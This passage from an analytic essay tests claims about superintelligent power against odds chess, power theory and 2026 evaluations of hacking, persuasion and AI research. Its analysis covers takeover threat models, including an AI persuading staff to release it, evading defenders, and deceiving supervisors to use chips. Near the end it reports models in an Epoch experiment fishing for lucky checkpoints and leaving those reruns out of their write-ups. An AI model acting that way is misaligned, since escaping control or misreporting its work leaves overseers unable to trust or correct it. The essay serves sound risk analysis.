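An average also assumes that strength on one issue makes up for weakness on another. If a plan requires success on all three issues, each side's lowest score may matter most, and the government's lowest score is 0.4 while the AI's is 0.1. A supporter could still justify the general claim by showing that the AI comes out ahead under any reasonable weights and any reasonable way of combining the scores, but this requires a large lead on most issues.

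### What a chess rating averages

Chess players do have an overall score that works. An Elo rating is a number that goes up when a player wins and down when the player loses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. The difference d between two ratings predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will take:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points predicts 76 per cent of the points, and a lead of 600 predicts 97 per cent.

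Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a parable about a man who won't accept such a score. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, considers himself top-tier because he is good at one opening. He dismisses Mr Neumann, whom most of the town considers its champion, as a jack of all trades and master of none. In a passage quoted in apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a character called Tessa grants that a single line of Elo scores is a simplification. She says it summarizes many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player, weighed across the positions likely to come up when these two men play.

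Tessa is right that listing complications doesn't make a large gap go away. Someone who answers every claim about superintelligence with "intelligence has many dimensions" is making Humman's mistake if the AI is ahead on nearly all of them. But Tessa's explanation also shows that a player's rating has two things Cline's index lacked: weights set by the positions that arise in actual games, and quick correction when it predicts badly, because the player keeps playing. Nobody has a record of contests between superintelligences and humanity from which to work out how much weight to give hacking relative to physical force.

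### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known argument for predicting that an AI would win, without predicting how it would win, is in Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G, at chess. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would predict the same move from either man. He can still predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. The prediction has content, because a draw or a win for Mr G would prove it wrong.

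Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he confidently expects to arrive at the airport. One reader of the essay found this unremarkable and compared it to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

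The argument is a good reply to critics who won't believe that a superintelligence would beat us unless they are told exactly how. We don't ask for such an explanation in chess, and a weaker player is badly placed to give one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument this way in their book.

The chess example doesn't answer the other questions, because the rules and setting of the game already fix the answers. "Kasparov will beat Mr G" specifies who has the power, over whom, and to do what: Kasparov can checkmate Mr G or make him resign. The starting position is equal, Mr G is the only opponent, and the game has to end within a few hours. Yudkowsky writes that he knows Kasparov's aims "within the confines of the chess board". Predicting that Kasparov would beat Mr G in a lawsuit or a fistfight would require different evidence.

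The friend has a car and fuel, and nobody is trying to keep the two of them from the airport. The thermostat will keep the room at 20°C only if the heater is big enough for the house. In each case we can ignore the steps because we already know the system has what it needs.

A supporter can reply that the missing details are easy to add. The AI's opponent is humanity, its goal is control, and it starts with far fewer resources than we have. A large enough advantage in skill would make up for the bad start, as when a grandmaster who starts without a queen beats a beginner. This argument does specify a scope and a domain, and chess offers a way to test its last step.

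### Chess without a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player begins without one or more pieces. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, had played over a million such games against people by December 2025. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on computers at his home.

Kaufman (2025) reported the matches against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. His posts in a discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, cover the games against Fabiano Caruana and Joel Benjamin and the games without a queen. The remaining results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

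| Leela starts without | Minutes per player + seconds per move | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 + 2 | Caruana, then world number two | Won 8.5 to 0.5 |
| A knight | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | Won 14 to 2 |
| A knight | 15 + 10 | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Classical (slow) | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
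| A rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 + 30 | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 + 1 | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20 to 14 |
| A queen | 1 + 0 | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the site Lichess | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

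These results are a reason to doubt that a large advantage in resources is obviously safe. In Jerusalem, masters and strong club players had an extra rook against a machine, hours to think, and prize money for wins and draws, but they lost more than three times as often as they won. Chess players had assumed for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. According to Leela Chess Zero's report on the event, every human win had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90.

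The same results show that the starting position matters. By the report's estimate, a player rated about 2400, a typical international master, would be an even match for Leela in slow games if given an extra rook. If given only an extra knight, the player would need to be a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Someone who knew only that Leela is far better than any human at ordinary chess couldn't have worked out these figures, which come from playing the games.

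The time limit also matters a great deal. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones, a gap of about 600 points. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in slow games, so extra time may be especially useful to a player who is ahead in material. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman guessed that the match Nakamura lost 14 to 2 with an extra knight would have been roughly even at ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

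Leela played at about the same speed in slow games as in fast ones. During Benjamin's match, its operators raised its thinking time from about a second a move to a second and a half, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman said this might be a coincidence. Still, Leela might do better in slow games than these results suggest if it thought for as long as its opponents.

Being good at ordinary chess wasn't enough for engines to win consistently when giving odds. Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds, though engines had been beating world champions at ordinary chess since the 1990s. Komodo Dragon, a strong engine, won 3 games and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters who had an extra knight. Early versions of Leela got worse as they lost more pieces and, according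 to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), sometimes played as if their missing bishops were still on the board.

The reason is that an ordinary engine expects its opponent to find the best replies. A player without a queen is lost against best replies, so the engine has little reason to prefer a move that sets a difficult problem to one that loses quietly. Joshi changed the search so that it stops improving its estimate of the opponent's replies after a set amount of calculation. The engine goes on expecting mistakes from the opponent while it calculates its own moves more deeply. He measured how often each version won without a queen against a fixed opponent:

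| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, examining twenty-five times as many positions made the engine play worse. More calculation helped consistently only when the engine had a realistic model of its opponent's mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler likewise writes that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension. For a takeover, the corresponding conversion assumption would be that skill makes up for missing resources if it includes knowing how these particular opponents go wrong. A superintelligence might well know this about people, but a high score on a general test wouldn't show that it does.

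Skill also needs something to work with. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one reader describes beating Leela when it started without either bishop or either knight. The reader lost repeatedly and drew once before winning, and concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search. With few pieces left, Leela had few possible moves, and a careful amateur could check them one by one. At the extreme, a lone king can never checkmate anyone, whoever is moving it. (The online statistics may also flatter Leela. The author of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suspects that people who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a smaller advantage, while people who lose keep trying.)

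An AI that starts on somebody else's computer could be like a chess player missing a knight or like one with only a king. We can't tell which from the comparison with chess, because we don't know how many "pieces" an internet connection or a few million dollars is worth. Chess also forbids some of the most useful things people could do in a real conflict, such as switching off the opponent's computer or calling in allies. Kaufman's prize for beating Leela excluded anyone suspected of getting help from another engine. A player with an extra queen and an ordinary engine to consult would be a heavy favourite.

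### The attacker's choice of issue

Both sides in chess have to play on the same board, but an attacker in a real conflict can choose the issue on which the defenders are weakest, and the defenders have to protect every one. The AI in the invented example would attack through networks, where it leads by 0.9 to 0.4, and avoid a fight with the army. If so, the average is the wrong measure, and we can expect the attacker to win even if we don't know which weakness it will find.

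This is probably the best argument for a general claim, because it explains why people could be ahead on most issues and still lose. It supports the claim that one issue is decisive, and it is a good answer to anyone who feels safe because AI systems have no armies.

However, the argument holds only if a win on the chosen issue carries over to the rest. Suppose the AI wins completely on networks, so that it can read every official's email and shut down every connected computer. The government still has its 0.9 in physical force, and can send soldiers to the data centres or cut the power. For the win on networks to be enough, the AI would have to keep the soldiers from receiving their orders, hide which data centres it was using, or make a threat so frightening that the government didn't dare send anyone. It would also have to do this before the government reacted.

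In the Arab oil embargo of 1973, one of Baldwin's examples, the weaker party chose the issue. The oil producers could not have fought the United States, but they could withhold oil. This gave them influence over some American policies but nothing close to control of the American government.

Whether a win in one case carries over to another depends partly on how the target reacts. Stefano Guzzini, a theorist of international relations, recalls that President Truman tried to impress Stalin at Potsdam in 1945 by telling him the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin pretended not to care, which made the bomb less useful in bargaining. People facing an AI's threat might likewise refuse to bargain, though this would be harder if the AI were already carrying out the threat in their cities.

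Defenders also make some of the choices, such as which machines to connect to a network, where to put the data centres and who has the keys. They can respond to an attack on one issue by acting on another, as when a company that can't remove an intruder from its computers unplugs them. A chess player who is ahead usually tries to exchange pieces, because a lead of five pieces to four is better than one of nine to eight. People with far more resources than an AI would likewise benefit from simplifying the conflict, for example by disconnecting systems they can do without.

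How far an AI's power must extend across domains depends on the outcome. To govern people, an AI would have to keep winning on many issues for years, while killing them might require only one or two wins. An attacker's ability to choose where to attack therefore supports a general claim about the power to destroy better than one about the power to rule.

### Generalising about power

Some political scientists object that Baldwin's demand leaves little to generalise about. Guzzini's *Structural power* (1993) explains why an overall ranking of states appealed to traditional realists, the scholars who explain world politics by the distribution of power. They could measure each state's share of the most effective means, then use it to explain who had won past confrontations and to advise governments about future ones. They could not do this as easily if they had to assess power separately for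 every issue and every target.

The objection applies with some force to AI. A government deciding whether to let a company build a superintelligence can't commission a separate study for every possible target, and the system might have been running for years by the time such studies were finished.

Baldwin conceded that attending to context makes theories less simple, but he thought this mattered less than it seemed. Since scope and domain can be broad, he hoped for "middle-level" theories, which cover a class of similar cases rather than all cases. He also cited mathematical work by Hayward Alker as proof that abstract models can treat power as having many dimensions.

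One middle-level claim about AI would be that AI attackers gain most against organisations that are slow to repair known flaws in their software. This covers thousands of organisations, and someone could test it by comparing break-ins at slow and fast ones. It would also be more useful to a regulator than an overall ranking, because it suggests what to do.

Baldwin also argued that stating the situation forces analysts to acknowledge assumptions they would otherwise leave implicit. Much writing about the balance of power, for example, assumes without saying so that "power" means the capacity to win wars. Writers on AI could likewise be assuming that power means the capacity to win a fight, or to outbid everyone in a market, and a reader would have no way to tell.

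Overall rankings may also owe some of their apparent success to circular reasoning. Guzzini notes that critics had long complained that realists explained outcomes by the distribution of power and, in some cases, judged power by the outcomes. If analysts revise a ranking after each war to put the winner on top, it will always fit past wars but be of little help in predicting the next one. This is a problem for claims about a superintelligence's power, which can only be predictions because no superintelligence has yet been in a conflict.

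### Power without a chosen target

Theorists of structural power object instead that Baldwin's questions suit an actor who picks a target and tries to change what it does. Power may also work through rules, markets and habits that favour some people over others, even when nobody has picked a target. Drezner (2019), in *Power*, quotes Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall, who wrote in 2005 that power has forms and expressions that "cannot be captured by a single formulation".

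Guzzini found that writers were using "structural power" for three different things:

- *Changing the rules*. Stephen Krasner distinguished getting one's way within existing institutions from changing the institutions themselves, as developing countries tried to do in their economic relations with rich ones. Guzzini argues that this fits into Baldwin's approach, because whoever changes the rules is still trying to influence somebody, only indirectly.
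- *Unintended effects*. Susan Strange argued that decisions in powerful countries affect people elsewhere whether or not anyone intends it. Guzzini's example is the European currency crisis of September 1992. Reunification had caused inflation in Germany, and the German central bank raised interest rates to control it. The higher rates helped to set off speculation against the British pound and the Italian lira, although the bank was dealing with a German problem.
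- *Impersonal effects*. Some arrangements benefit certain people and harm others without any particular actor producing the result. Guzzini suggests calling this "governance" and keeping the word "power" for what actors do.

AI could have effects of all these kinds. If most banks used similar AI systems to decide on loans, some people might find it hard to borrow anywhere, even though neither the banks nor the systems aimed to exclude them. An analyst who looked only for an AI trying to defeat someone would miss this effect.

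The objection is a good reason to drop the requirement that the AI must have chosen its targets, but not to stop asking who is affected and how. Guzzini himself identifies whose currencies came under attack in 1992 and explains why Germany could avoid adjustments that other countries had to make. The claim that AI systems will have "structural power over humanity" is as incomplete as the claims it was meant to replace until someone specifies which people will lose which options. It also supports a claim about takeover only weakly, since people can suffer from a badly designed banking system and still be able to change it.

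### How long the AI has

Drezner thinks scholars disagree about power partly because they have different periods in mind and rarely say so. In a crisis, states have to use what they already have, because they can't quickly turn an attractive ideology into troops, or money into weapons that don't exist yet. Over decades they can do both, and people's preferences and loyalties may change too. The longer the period, he argues, the more things an analyst has to count as power. Baldwin agreed in a later book that time is crucial to how fungible a resource is.

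Two people who disagree about how powerful a superintelligence would be could both be right if they have different periods in mind. An AI that has two weeks before its owners notice something can use only the accounts, computers and knowledge it can reach in that time. An AI that people trust for thirty years could turn money into factories, and factories into political influence, without doing anything that looked like an attack. Saying that an AI would find a way to get what it lacked is a much stronger claim about two weeks than about thirty years.

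Drezner points to a second hidden assumption, about whether using power makes an actor stronger or weaker over time. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who wrote a classic study of power in the 1960s, suggested both possibilities on a single page. Writers on takeover often assume that power grows with use, as each computer the AI acquires helps it acquire the next. That is plausible for an AI that earns money and invests it, but an AI that breaks into computers may become weaker, because each break-in that defenders notice gives them a reason to repair the flaw and look for the intruder.

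More time also helps the people opposing an AI. In odds chess, people given an extra rook did far better with ninety minutes than with three, against an equally strong engine. A slow takeover would give an AI longer to convert its skill into money, allies and machines, but it would also give people longer to notice it and use the advantages they started with. Which effect is greater will depend on whether people know they are in a contest, as chess players always do.

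## Specified claims tested: computer networks, persuasion and AI research

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could take over. But by December 2026, researchers had tested narrower claims that answer nearly all of the eight questions. The best evidence was on breaking into computer networks, persuading people, and doing AI research. The experimenters always supplied something an AI system would have to obtain for itself in a real conflict, such as a foothold in the network or a person willing to talk.

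### A network with nobody guarding it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

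Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

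| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. This suggests that such models can do more than repeat attacks they have read about.

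The full claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra, working alone with its safeguards off and some initial access, can compromise one well-secured but unguarded company network, and that this typically takes less than a day and costs a few hundred dollars. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its probability of success is high, but twelve runs are too few to estimate it precisely. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. The network was very unlikely to have been compromised without the attempt, so Dahl's subtraction makes almost no difference here.

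Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work were off, a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

How much the safeguards matter depends on who is supposed to have the power. They matter a great deal if it is a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account, but much less if it is the developer, who can switch them off. An AI system pursuing its own aims might ignore its training to refuse, but it would still have to get past any filters the developer runs separately.

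The missing defenders matter more for claims about takeover, because those claims are about people who resist. Over fifteen hours, a company's security staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. Zero Energy can't show whether they would have noticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of the two successful models, offers a hint. On tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent at simulated network attacks, up from 94. At evasion it scored 52 per cent, up from 51. So the model that solved Zero Energy was much better at breaking in than the one that failed, but hardly any better at evasion. On a range without defenders, a model can do better by improving at breaking in alone.

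In other ways the test was harder than real life. The models had to break into one particular network that followed many recommended security practices, whereas a real attacker can skip a company like that and look for a less secure one. At $168 a try, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts. If an AI system needed money or computers and could take them from anyone, it could fail in most of its attempts and still get some.

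OpenAI's definition of dangerous hacking ability comes close to what Baldwin asked for. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. This definition specifies the targets, the means and much of the opposition, whereas "superhuman at hacking" would specify none of them.

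OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the "Critical" rating at its launch in November, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. Those results support the second route to the rating better than the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and not many real systems. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have different standards for "hardened", which is a reason to describe the target rather than rely on the adjective.

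### Attacks on real organisations

Evidence about real victims has to come from what criminals and spies have done with AI. The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with software that security teams use to test their own defences. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents.

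The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

These attacks have a real domain, the people who own and depend on the computers. But the power belongs to the human attackers, who use AI as one of their tools. Many of them would have attacked somebody anyway, so AI's contribution is the increase in the number and success of attacks. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

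An AI agent can succeed at hacking and still get nothing from the victim. In a *ransomware* attack, the attacker encrypts the victim's data and demands money for restoring it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attack called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote part of its own attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. However, an analyst at the security firm Expel said that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the payment, and that it had encrypted the data in a way that made it unrecoverable. If he is right, the victim could not have paid the attacker or recovered the data by paying. The agent could destroy the data, but it had no way left to make the victim do anything. A more careful agent would not make these mistakes, and they may soon disappear, but they show that extortion requires more than access to the victim's systems.

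Defenders can use the same abilities. Early in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne still expected one, because AI made it possible to find and exploit, on an enormous scale, flaws that organisations had tolerated for years. Each repair protects only those who install it, so AI may widen the gap between organisations that keep their software up to date and those that don't, and "power over computer networks" could come to mean power over the second group.

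The NCSC had been more sceptical in 2025, when its analysts judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Zero Energy doesn't strictly refute this, since the target wasn't a real organisation. But two models completed the whole attack on a realistic network without human help, a month before 2027 began. The agency's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told all organisations that their risks had changed.

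A completely successful break-in gives an attacker power over machines, but gaining power over people takes a further step. Nobody worked at the company in Zero Energy, so the models had no power over anyone. At a real company, an attacker that wanted to do more than steal a secret or wreck a machine would still have to turn its access into a threat that the owners believed.

### A flaw in something nobody uses

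A capability can also be real and impressive while its domain is empty. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Suppose an AI system finds a serious flaw in a new signature scheme that human experts missed when they examined it. No bank or government uses the scheme yet, and its designers withdraw it when they hear of the flaw.

The discovery gives the system no power over anyone. If anything it protects the people who would later have relied on the scheme.

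The same discovery could have a huge domain if millions of computers already depended on the scheme and the system found a practical attack and told nobody. Changing the signatures on that many machines might take years, and until then the system might be able to pass off its own messages as genuine. The discovery would give its finder power only if people used the scheme, the finder kept the secret, and nobody else found the same flaw first. None of these conditions depends on how clever the attack is, and the last gets harder to meet as more people have access to equally good models.

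### Opinions, signatures and donations

An AI's power to persuade is always power over somebody. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers compared the two groups' final ratings. This comparison measures the AI's effect on opinions in the same way that Dahl's subtraction measures an effect on actions.

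On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. When the researchers went back to some participants a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Baldwin counted beliefs among the things power can affect, so changing people's opinions is already a kind of power. Its scope here is what people tell a researcher about a policy. To be useful in a takeover, persuasion would normally have to change what people do, and a model that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested both with 14,779 people. AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition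 by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. Providing information was the best strategy for changing opinions, but all eight strategies aimed at behaviour changed behaviour more than it did.

This makes opinion surveys an unreliable way to estimate how much AI could get people to do. The estimate could be too high or too low, and a small effect on opinions doesn't mean a small effect on actions. The result also bears on fungibility, because it suggests that even within persuasion, a skill that works for one purpose may not carry over to a closely related one.

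In one experiment in a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus to charity. The researchers told the model to offer concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. It got people to give 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they usually persuade by voice and had to write instead, but this matters less since an AI system could choose to communicate in writing too.

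Hackenburg and his co-authors had found that models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. They had expected that AI might overtake even the best human persuaders because it can produce such claims almost instantly.

In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If this trend continued, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Training a model specifically to persuade, or changing the general training it got after the main phase, often made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. With extra training in persuasion, a small open model matched a much larger one from OpenAI.

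So the ability to change opinions doesn't automatically increase with a model's size, which is a problem for arguments that treat persuasion as a by-product of general intelligence. The finding is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because it comes from models from early 2025 and before, and a superintelligence could train itself to persuade or invent strategies that none of these models used. But the researchers also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to persuasion, in which case more intelligence would not help beyond a certain point.

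### Willing and wary listeners

The participants in these experiments were willing to listen. Those in Hackenburg's study were online workers who could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee. They stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so many probably found the conversation interesting. The researchers doubt that people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a paid survey, when they have other things to do.

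Some participants disagreed with the model at the start, but disagreement is different from distrust. A person who opposes a tax may still be happy to hear the case for it. A bank employee who has just had fraud training may hang up as soon as a caller mentions a password, however good the caller's argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that nearly 30 per cent of the model's factual claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average. A listener who checks the model's claims might catch some of these errors and stop believing its other claims.

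An AI that wants one guard to let it out doesn't need to persuade everybody. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each of a company's 200 employees has a 1 per cent chance of doing what an AI asks. If it could ask them all without consequences, the chance that at least one would comply is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

Now suppose that each person it asks also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request, after which the company blocks it. The AI succeeds only if somebody complies before anyone makes a report, and with enough people to ask, the chance of that is

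0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Its persuasive ability is the same in both cases, but it succeeds only a fifth as often. Researchers would have to measure the chance of a report as well as the chance of compliance to find out what such a system could do to a forewarned company, and experiments on petitions and donations have no equivalent of a report.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The charity experiment partly tests the prediction about persuasion. The AI was clearly better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give away part of their bonus. If losing less than a pound counts as acting against one's interest, the prediction has failed.

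Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that giving to charity doesn't count, because many people are glad to have done it, while few would be glad to have given a stranger their savings or the keys to a data centre. The prediction about acts that people would later regret still stands, mostly because these experiments didn't ask anyone to do such things. But it is harder to defend than it was in 2025, because its defenders now have to explain why an advantage over professionals in persuading people to make small sacrifices would vanish when the sacrifices are large. The obvious explanation is that people would be warier of large requests, and it may be right.

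Results on persuasion don't settle the prediction about forecasting. In October 2025, a group of expert forecasters still outperformed the best model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in about November 2026. Even if they did, that would not refute the prediction, which is about whether AI will do meaningfully better than trained people, not just as well.

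### AI that speeds up AI research

Research ability is especially important in arguments about superintelligence because an AI that improves AI might gain every other ability that way. Two sets of results from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how much research ability models have.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation organisation METR. They measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

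AI models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tried something closer to a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise the experiment:

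1. Epoch chose a recent invention by human researchers, a training method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.
2. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that run AI.
3. It asked each model to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, with no internet access.
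4. It compared the improvement with the one SDPO had achieved.

Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. This fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the slowness of Sol's method and excluded gains that came from luck. Fable 5's method didn't really improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so carrying out the idea must have been difficult, as well as thinking of it.

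Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reports two case studies in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two best, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its work.

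The two sets of results are about different kinds of work, and they conflict less than they seem to. An AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do it alone. If AI instantly does the part of the work that used to take a share p of the time, and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of the work, including some of the judgment and invention that models are still bad at.

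There is evidence for a roughly twofold speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight.

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In the formula above, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to AI doing between about a quarter and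 two-thirds of the work. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his army of copies, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would require AI to take over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the first part. METR found nothing that would prevent this, but the SDPO experiment suggests that the remaining work includes some of the hardest tasks. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better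 on such tasks than models from a year earlier would have.

### Over whom does research give power?

Suppose Cotra's extrapolation is right. A better training method still doesn't get anybody to do anything. Several more steps would have to follow before an AI system's research ability gave it power over people outside the company:

1. It gets chips to run its experiments on. At present the developer owns the chips and decides who uses them.
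2. The research produces a model that is better at something people can't ignore, such as hacking or designing weapons.
3. Somebody runs the new model with access to the outside world, or it gets that access by itself.
4. The new model acts for whoever is supposed to gain the power. If that is the developer, the model must follow instructions. If it is the older AI system, the new one must share its aims or have a reason to cooperate.
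5. Other people's models don't catch up before the new one acts.

The developer can easily take the first three steps because it has the chips, the customers, and the legal right to use the chips and serve the customers. Research ability is therefore already a power resource for AI companies, especially against their competitors. Anthropic made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently regards such knowledge as an advantage over them.

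An AI system working against its developer would find the same steps much harder, since it would have to use the developer's chips without consent. It would probably get access to them by deceiving the people who supervise the research. In Epoch's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a useless method looked better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol didn't mention its reruns. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion.

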